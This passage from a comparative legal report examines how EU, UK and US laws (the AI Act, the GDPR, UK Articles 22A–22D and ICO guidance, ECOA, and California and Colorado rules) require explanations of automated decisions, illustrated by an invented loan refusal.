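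If the fine stands, companies will have a strong financial reason to comply with both articles. But it doesn't compensate the drivers, and it came at least four years after the incidents. A driver who wanted to contest a suspension needed to know the reason that week. The case also shows that a good explanation doesn't always make an automated decision lawful. If none of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies, the organisation may not take the decision by machine alone.

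### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems for recruitment, education, law enforcement, access to public benefits and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation.

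| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| 26(11) | Deployer | Tell people that a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them | 2 December 2027 |
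| 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, mark AI-generated content, and disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain an individual decision to the person it affects, on request | 2 August 2026, but with little or no effect so far |

Article 13 is meant to ensure that a bank which buys a scoring system understands it well enough to use it properly. It gives the public nothing directly. Where applicable, however, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, and without that information the bank would struggle to explain a refusal to its customer. The GDPR's duty to disclose automated decision-making clearly covers solely automated decisions, but may not cover others. By contrast, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require the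 lender to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

Article 50 is the only one of the four that organisations clearly have to follow today. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. If the lender takes applications through a chatbot, the provider must make sure the applicant knows she is talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. But Article 50 doesn't entitle her to the reasons for a refusal.

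### How Article 86 reaches decisions with a human in the loop

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain to them, in a "clear and meaningful" way, what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt, and other EU or national laws can make further exceptions.

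Article 86 of the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose the loan officer looks at the score of 370, reads the applicant's bank statements, considers both properly and refuses the loan. Article 22 doesn't apply, because the human involvement was meaningful, and so the right recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may not apply either. Article 86 would still apply, because she based her decision at least partly on the score. The lender would have to explain how the score affected the decision and what else counted, including the officer's own reasons.

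How much the lender would have to reveal about the score itself is less certain. Explaining "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" could mean saying only that the officer consulted a credit score and gave it considerable weight. The Court of Justice might interpret the phrase more broadly, as it did with "meaningful information" in the GDPR. An applicant who was told only that a score was used would be unable to contest the score.

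Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR now provides it for solely automated decisions that use someone's personal data, so Article 86 matters mainly for decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86 also covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the lender's staff set the scorecard's points by hand, it may not count as AI, and the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR. The case for counting it as AI is stronger if a program learned the points from data on past borrowers.

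### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of a package known as the digital omnibus, postponed some of these rules a few days before that date. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices.

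Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending law doesn't change it, so it began to apply on the general date, 2 August 2026. But two other provisions hinder anyone who tries to use it.

Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, and it is among the postponed provisions. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a lender could argue that no system listed in Annex III counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to them. A loan applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that credit scoring is on that list whether or not Article 6 applies. This reply has some force, but Article 6 also exempts listed systems that don't pose a significant risk, and until it applies there is no clear way to tell which systems are exempt.

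Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act applies to its "operators" only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms in its definitions that "operators" include deployers. Article 111(2) covers every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026. Read literally, it therefore exempts today's lenders from Article 86 and the rest of the high-risk regime.

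A court could read the provision more narrowly. The recital to the amending law describes it as a grace period to give providers of high-risk systems enough time, and explaining a decision to a customer doesn't require redesigning a product. Legal commentary has not resolved the question, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on Article 86. Neither Goodwin nor *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, discusses the article. The literal reading seems stronger. A person who relies on Article 86 today will probably fail, and would do better to use the GDPR where it applies.

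The exemption for existing systems has no end date for private companies, although public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030. A lender that installs a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Lenders do update their models, but it is uncertain whether retraining one on newer borrowers would count as a significant change of design. When the postponement was still a proposal, the Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), a committee of the Dutch parliament on fundamental rights, warned that it gave companies an incentive to bring systems to market before the new date. The committee also noted that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as those on transparency.

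When the right takes full effect, people can try to enforce it by complaining to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. But FPF reported in 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint theirs.

### A separate right for borrowers

Someone refused a loan may have a better option in the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of a consumer's personal data, even if a person is also involved in the decision. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

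For consumer loans, this largely fills the gap left by the delay to Article 86. Górski notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's. That makes the GDPR an important guide to what a lender must explain, although not everyone agrees. If courts accept the GDPR as a guide, the standards in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would apply to the loan officer's decision as well as to the computer's. The directive has no equivalent for job applicants or benefit claimants.

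### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The AI amendments were half of a package that the European Commission presented in November 2025. The other half, which includes changes to the GDPR, covers digital and data rules more broadly, according to a report by the French Sénat. Lawmakers rushed the AI half through because of the August deadline. The other half is still in the legislative process, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the consultancy usd, predicts agreement in the first half of 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore remains unchanged in the EU, although the UK has already replaced its own version.

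The Commission's proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with conditions under which organisations may take them. The three grounds would stay the same, but the contract ground would become easier to use. At present, a lender has difficulty arguing that an automated refusal is "necessary" for a contract if a loan officer could have made the decision instead. Under the proposal, it would not matter whether a human could have made it.

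This would probably lead to more solely automated decisions. It need not weaken the right to an explanation of them, because Article 15 would still apply to decisions under Article 22. More people might have that right, because organisations that now involve a human in decisions to avoid Article 22 would have less reason to do so.

Another of the Commission's proposed changes could make the right harder to use by letting controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might accuse an applicant of such abuse if she asks for an explanation because she wants the loan or is preparing to sue. She would have a good answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest the decision. But she might have to go to court to make the lender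 accept it.

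## What does the United Kingdom require?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its main duty to explain automated decisions is in the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that it kept after leaving the EU. Parliament rewrote the relevant articles, and the changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make many more significant decisions by computer alone, but they have to give each person information about the decision without waiting for a request. This duty doesn't apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. A public body may then still have to give reasons under the common law, the rules that judges have developed through past cases, but a private lender generally doesn't.

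### Guidance and principles, but no AI bill

In 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which drew partly on the views of citizens' juries. The guidance is advisory and describes six types of explanation.

| Type | What it covers | What the invented lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain terms | Two missed payments took 80 points off her score |
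| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review | The name of the team that runs the scorecard, and how to reach it |
| Data | The data behind the decision and behind the system | Her income, payment record and time at her address, and the past loans used to set the points |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated like others | How refusal rates compare between groups |
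| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often accepted applicants fail to repay |
| Impact | How the system and its decisions may affect people | What the refusal could mean for her later applications |

Organisations are supposed to choose among the six types of explanation according to the setting, the stakes and the audience. In October 2026, the ICO still listed the guidance among its existing work (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

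The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". By "appropriate" it meant in proportion to the risk. It wanted the people a system affects to have enough information to enforce their rights, but it accepted that nobody can always explain a system's logic in terms humans understand. The government didn't put the principles into law. The law firm White & Case says this approach helps businesses because they deal with regulators they already know, but that each regulator may interpret the principles differently. A lender, for example, answers to both the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority, so it could face two interpretations of "appropriate".

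The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. It asked what measures could make the use of AI more transparent and explainable to the public, and whether people had adequate ways to challenge it. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee concluded that if nobody can follow a model's reasoning, the model's outputs need stronger testing. A refused applicant wouldn't learn from such testing what counted against her, so this conclusion addresses only part of what the committee asked.

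The committee had also pointed out that the government's legislative programme for 2023 contained no AI law, according to Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the House of Lords, then proposed one himself. Another Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in March 2025, did not get past its first reading, according to RPC's *Part 1* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) notes that the government's own "long-promised AI Bill" had still not appeared.

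Ministers have since given different signals about whether it ever will. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain passes further laws of its own (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

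Even if these plans succeed, they will probably do little for someone who has been refused a loan. The transparency in Burnham's proposed international agreement would come from the companies that develop AI systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's October proposal to give itself powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law with greater transparency, but the government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators. For the foreseeable future, people will have to seek an explanation under data protection law.

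### From prohibition to permission

Until February 2026, the UK's Article 22 was much the same as the EU's, with the same three exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change isn't retroactive, so someone refused by a computer in January 2026 still has to rely on the old article.

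Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and keeps the EU's test for whether a decision is significant.

Article 22B still requires an organisation that uses special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, to have either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. It also bars any organisation from relying on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. Otherwise, organisations can use the ordinary grounds for handling personal data. The invented lender, which uses no special category data, could rely on its legitimate interests, meaning a business reason that the applicant's interests don't outweigh. It no longer has to show that a contract makes the automated refusal necessary.

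Article 22C requires safeguards whenever an organisation takes such a decision. They must at least:

1. provide the person with information about the decision;
2. enable the person to make representations, which means giving their side;
3. enable the person to obtain human intervention;
4. enable the person to contest the decision.

Article 22D lets ministers add to the safeguards by regulation. It also lets them specify cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, which gives them some control over how many decisions the safeguards cover.

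The duty to provide information is new to this part of the law. In the EU, people have to request an explanation under Article 15. But the UK text refers only to "information about decisions". A lender could argue that it only has to tell applicants, in a single sentence, that a computer refused their application. UK courts may take the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when they interpret the phrase, but it doesn't bind them. The ICO's interpretation is the fullest so far.

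### What people must be told, and when

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Its section *What rights do people have?* (2026) identifies three moments when an organisation must give people information.

| Moment | What the organisation has to provide | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| When it collects personal data | The fact that it makes automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic, and the likely consequences | A notice on the application form that a computer scores applicants on income, payment record and time at their address |
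| When the person asks for their data | The same information, and details of automated decisions it has already made about them | Her data, the score of 370 and the refusal |
| When it makes an automated decision | Information about that decision, and how to challenge it | A letter giving the reasons for her refusal |

If the lender gets data from somewhere else, such as a credit reference agency, it has up to a month to give her the general information. In the ICO's example, an online retailer that offers credit gives a short summary when people sign up, links to more detail, and later shows notices explaining how it will use particular purchases to set credit terms. All of this has to be in plain language, and the ICO advises against overly technical accounts of algorithms or code.

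The letter explaining a decision has to be about the person's own case. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), repeating the privacy notice isn't enough, because the aim is for the person to understand what in their case influenced the outcome. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. An organisation must explain how it reached the decision and give a concise rationale for it. It should state which factors contributed, whether it used profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour), and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. For a loan, the ICO suggests that people might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and what risk factors the system identified.

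An organisation must also understand the rules or factors behind its decisions well enough to explain them. As in the EU, using an opaque model does not excuse it from this. The ICO adds that the system should produce an audit trail showing the main points in each decision. The applicant may never see this record, but a regulator could compare it with what the lender told her.

The draft is less helpful to people who want a different outcome next time, because the ICO's suggested contents don't include what would have changed the result. The invented lender could probably comply without telling the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan.

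### When human involvement is meaningful

The applicant gets such a letter only if the lender's system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. People can dispute whether the system made a decision and whether a human was meaningfully involved.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system that only applies a rule set by a human isn't making a decision of its own. One example is a machine that rejects payment cards a shop has chosen not to accept. The invented lender probably couldn't claim the same for its scorecard on the grounds that its staff fixed the points and the threshold in advance. Unlike the shop's rule, which involves no judgement about the customer, the scorecard evaluates facts about the applicant to estimate how risky she is. It is closer to a lettings platform that analyses someone's payment behaviour and rental history before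 letting or refusing a property, which the ICO treats as making a decision. The ICO also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect.

The ICO, like the EU's data protection authorities, expects the person involved in a decision to have the authority to change it and to consider the relevant data. It also expects them to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They have to review every case before the decision takes effect. If the loan officer checks one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the scorecard or typing in an applicant's details doesn't count as involvement in the decisions the scorecard later produces. The ICO does count the involvement of an HR manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system and then decides whether to warn an employee for lateness.

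The human reviewer must be able to influence the decision in practice as well as formally. If the loan officer has the authority to overrule the score but gets 30 seconds per file and no training in how the scorecard works, the lender will struggle to show that her involvement is meaningful. Complex profiling makes this even harder, because she may be unable to question a result she can't follow.

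### The refused applicant's options

If the lender's software scores the applicant at 370 and sends a refusal, the lender has to explain the refusal and should tell her at the same time how to challenge it. The letter quoted near the start of the report gives her score, the threshold and the effect of the missed payments, which would cover most of what the ICO asks for. The lender should also say that it used her income and time at her address, whether the payment record came from a credit reference agency, and how to ask for a review.

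If she missed only one payment, she can send proof and ask a human to look again. The reviewer should have access to all the data the system used, consider her new evidence and have the authority to reverse the refusal. The corrected record would take her over the threshold. The lender must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. Even a month may be too long for someone who needed the loan to pay a deposit on a flat.

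Even if the record is right, she can point out that she missed both payments while in hospital. The reviewer has to consider this, but the law doesn't entitle her to a loan or require the lender to justify giving ten points for each year at the same address.

If the loan officer studies the score along with the applicant's bank statements and then refuses her, the four safeguards don't apply. She can ask for a copy of her personal data and have errors corrected, which would be enough to fix a wrongly recorded payment. But Article 22C doesn't entitle her to the reasons for the refusal, and the UK has no counterpart to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which is designed to cover decisions like this one. The lender may have fewer duties to her because a human was involved, even if the officer gave great weight to the score.

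### What the ICO found in recruitment

A company that wrongly believes its human involvement is meaningful won't provide the safeguards, and the people affected may never learn that the decision was automated. The ICO reported signs of this in *Recruitment Rewired*, which it published with the draft guidance. It had gathered evidence from about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

The ICO's main finding was that many of the employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Its evidence suggested that they had fewer safeguards in place than the law required. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) summarises the report as finding that several employers didn't realise, or didn't acknowledge, that they were making such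 decisions, and that they weren't adequately telling candidates. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that where employers said staff reviewed the results, the review was often inconsistent or superficial.

Evidence from about 30 employers doesn't establish how common the problem is across the country, and "likely" is not a finding that any of them broke the law. The result still matters for explanation, because a rejected candidate who has been told that "our team" considered her application has no reason to ask for human intervention. The safeguards depend on the employer classifying its own process correctly, and the employer has an incentive to classify the process as human.

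### Guidance in draft and a code to come

The draft guidance was due to become final in the summer of 2026, after a consultation that closed on 29 May. It seems to be late. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Privacy Laws & Business, a new body called the Information Commission has replaced the Information Commissioner's Office. It still uses the initials ICO.

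A statutory code will follow the guidance. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) require the ICO to write a code of practice on using personal data to develop and use AI and to make automated decisions. The code must include a part on children's data. The regulations don't impose new duties on businesses, but the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account where it is relevant, and that the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Ordinary guidance doesn't have that status. The ICO's *Our plan of action* (2025) says the code will cover transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and people's rights and redress.

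The code isn't expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO was still collecting evidence for it in November 2026, when its call for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking and buying on someone's behalf, closed on the 20th. Until the code takes effect, a lender that gives only a vague explanation can argue that it is disagreeing with a draft. The lender would be taking a risk, because the duty in Article 22C is already binding and breaking the rules on automated decisions can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

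### When AI advises and an official decides

Public bodies have further duties, which matter most when a human makes the final decision. Suppose a council uses a computer model to score applications for housing support, and an officer reads each file, considers the score and decides. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, Article 22C doesn't apply, but an unsuccessful applicant can still ask a court to review whether the council acted lawfully.

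The common law doesn't impose a general duty on public bodies to give reasons. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed this but held that fairness can require reasons in a particular case. The Home Secretary therefore had to give reasons to prisoners serving life sentences if he departed from the minimum term that judges had recommended. The prisoners had a great deal at stake, and without reasons they couldn't tell whether they had grounds for a challenge. Soon afterwards the High Court held that a funding council didn't have to explain its rating of a dental institute's research, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. Legislation requires reasons in many cases where the common law doesn't. People who claim benefits, for example, can usually ask for a written statement of reasons.

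A decision about someone's home is more like a prison term than a research rating, so a court might well require the council to give reasons. These can be short, but in *South Bucks v Porter*, a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords held that they must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did on the main disputed issues. If an applicant had argued that damp in her flat was making her child ill, "The system gave your application a low priority" would probably not be enough. The officer would have to explain their view of that argument.

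It is less clear whether the officer would have to explain the score. If she gave sound reasons of her own and treated the score as one piece of evidence, a court might not ask how the model produced it. If the score determined the outcome, her reasons would be incomplete without it. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* asks how an authority could comply with any duty to give reasons if it doesn't understand the part AI played in the decision.

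The officer's second duty is to ask the right question and take reasonable steps, before deciding, to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock, a judge in the House of Lords, described this duty in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability, and the Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. The Lords ruled against the Education Secretary.

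Under the *Tameside* duty, the housing officer would have to find out what the score measures, what data it rests on and when it tends to be wrong. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs. This gives the council a legal reason to demand an explanation from its supplier, even if it owes none to the applicant. But *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* classifies the duty as part of the test of rationality, and courts applying that test leave officials a lot of room. A court will generally intervene only if no reasonable authority would have thought the inquiries made were sufficient. An officer who had read a short summary of the model's accuracy might have done enough.

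The Court of Appeal was stricter in a 2020 case about South Wales Police, which used facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. The court held that the force had failed in its duty to consider the effect on equality because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't release the force from its duty. A council that buys an opaque scoring model may therefore be unable to use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not checking the model for bias.

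Officials must also use their own judgement. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who can choose among several outcomes but starts answering only yes or no because an algorithm recommends one or the other. That would unlawfully restrict the official's discretion. The housing officer would face the same objection if she refused everyone below a certain score without considering their circumstances.

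Courts have rarely had to decide how far these duties apply to AI systems, so the answer remains uncertain. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) found very few legal challenges to automated decision-making in the UK over ten years, even though automation is widespread in government. Some disputes end before a judge can rule, as in 2020, when campaigners took the Home Office to court over an algorithm that sorted visa applications and the Home Office withdrew it. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is partly meant to let people find out which systems exist. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has included automated decisions by public bodies in its latest programme, according to Local Government Lawyer.

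### Did the reform weaken protection?

Critics can point to the government's own description of the new rules as a "more permissive framework", which Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes. Before the reform, the lender needed one of three grounds to let a computer refuse an applicant. Now it can usually go ahead, and the applicant has to object afterwards. That favours people who have the time and confidence to complain. It also makes protection depend on the safeguards working, and evidence from recruitment suggests that they often don't.

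Enforcement may not make up for this. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that in June 2026 critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action. Someone whose complaint gets no result can sue, but few people would do so over a refused loan. The remaining restrictions also depend on the type of data, not the seriousness of the decision. A lender can let a computer refuse someone a mortgage because of her payment record without meeting the tests that would apply if the computer had used her health records.

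Supporters reply that the old rules were hard to apply and protected people less than they seemed to. Kirsop, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code facilitate automated decision making*, called the old rules "cumbersome and hard to navigate" and welcomed the reduced need for consent. Consent was often a weak protection, because a borrower who needs a loan will tick the box. The new law also includes the test of meaningful human involvement, which previously came from guidance. As under the EU's proposed change, companies have less reason to add a token human reviewer, although they may still do so to avoid the cost of the safeguards.

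The safeguard on information also supports this side. It applies whether the organisation relies on a contract, consent or its legitimate interests, and people don't have to ask for the information. Public bodies seem to take this duty seriously. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government innovation office, warns that having to explain the logic of decisions clearly may be a barrier to using the new freedom widely.

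The two cases are partly about different things. The reform clearly weakened the protection against solely automated decisions. On explanation, the new text is stronger than the old one, provided that courts accept the ICO's reading of "information about decisions" and that organisations admit when a decision is automated. An applicant who receives a specific and truthful letter is better off than she would have been under the old Article 22, but one who is wrongly told that a human decided loses the old prohibition without gaining anything in return.

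## How do other countries frame the duty to explain?

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, and its rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Newer laws in California, Colorado, Canada, South Korea, China and Brazil apply specifically to decisions that involve automated systems. They differ mainly in how large a part the system must play before the decision has to be explained, and in whether the affected person has to request the explanation. India's data protection law contains no such duty.

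### Reasons for every refusal of credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating, and in 1976 added a duty to give reasons. Regulation B, the detailed rules under the act, applies the duty to "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms. The lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

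The reasons must be the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't only cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must also describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so a lender may not hide an embarrassing reason by giving a different one.

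Under the official interpretation, a lender using a scorecard can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose the invented lender operated in the United States and its narrowly accepted applicants had the averages below.

| Factor | Her points | Average for narrowly accepted applicants | Difference |
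|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +120 | +110 | +10 |
| Missed payments in the last year | −80 | −40 | −40 |
| Years at current address | +30 | +35 | −5 |

Missed payments are the main reason, and time at her address is a distant second. If the lender listed both, its notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a personal loan. The main reasons are missed payments on credit accounts and your length of residence. We used a report from [name, address and telephone number of the credit agency]. The agency did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You have 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of your report, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds such as race, sex, marital status or age. [Name and address of the regulator] oversees our compliance with that law.

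A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the paragraph about the credit agency. That paragraph helps the applicant if the agency has wrongly recorded a missed payment. But the notice doesn't show that she scored 370 and needed 400, that missed payments lowered her score eight times as much as her address did, or that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Regulation B doesn't require any of this. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

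The rule's strength is that nobody has to work out whether a decision was automated. If the loan officer refused her after reading her bank statements, she would still be entitled to the principal reasons. She could also sue the lender for leaving them out, without waiting for a regulator to act. But an applicant who accepts a more expensive loan than she asked for has not suffered "adverse action" under Regulation B, so the lender doesn't owe her reasons. The rule is also limited to credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act extends to insurance and employment, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, but its notices mainly tell people where the information about them came from.

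### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

A lender that uses a complex model has no table of points to compare. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders using complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons, and that a lender can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. A lender that uses a second technique to approximate the model's reasons has to check that the approximation is accurate. A lender that can't produce accurate reasons can't lawfully use the model for these decisions.

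A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the sample form in Regulation B that lists common reasons for refusal. Lenders may not tick the nearest item on the list if the real reason is something else. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops and what she buys, giving "purchasing history" as the reason is probably too vague.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first circular among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. The agency gave the general reason that its policy is now to avoid issuing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice didn't question the documents' content or conclusions.

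The withdrawal left in place Regulation B's duty to give reasons and the official interpretation of it. Neither makes an exception for complexity, so a lender that can't explain its model's refusals is probably still breaking the law. But the agency has withdrawn its plain statement to that effect, which removes some of the pressure on lenders to choose models they can explain.

### California: a duty that ends when a human decides

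California regulates automated decision-making technology under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025 and that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

The rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply if a loan officer signs whatever the scorecard produces, but not if the officer studies each file and meets the other two conditions.

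Before a business covered by California's rules collects data to use in the system, it must say what the system is for, which kinds of data affect the output, what part any human plays, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. After the decision, a person can ask how the system processed her data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. California therefore requires more detail than Regulation B, because the answer includes the score itself, but the person has to request it. The business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with some exceptions, such as for certain hiring tools.

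California's rules count lending as a significant decision, but the invented applicant might gain little from that because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes most of what a consumer tells a lender when applying for a loan. The rules also exempt businesses below all of the state privacy law's size thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue. The rules are likely to matter more to job applicants and tenants dealing with large companies.

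### Colorado: a duty that survives human involvement

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was still treating 1 January as the starting date.

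Colorado's test is whether the system's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. If the loan officer weighs the score of 370 against the applicant's bank statements and refuses her partly because of the score, the law applies. California's rules would not apply to the same decision even without the exemption for financial data.

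Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, its developer and the types and sources of data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. A lender can put all this in the notice it already sends under ECOA.

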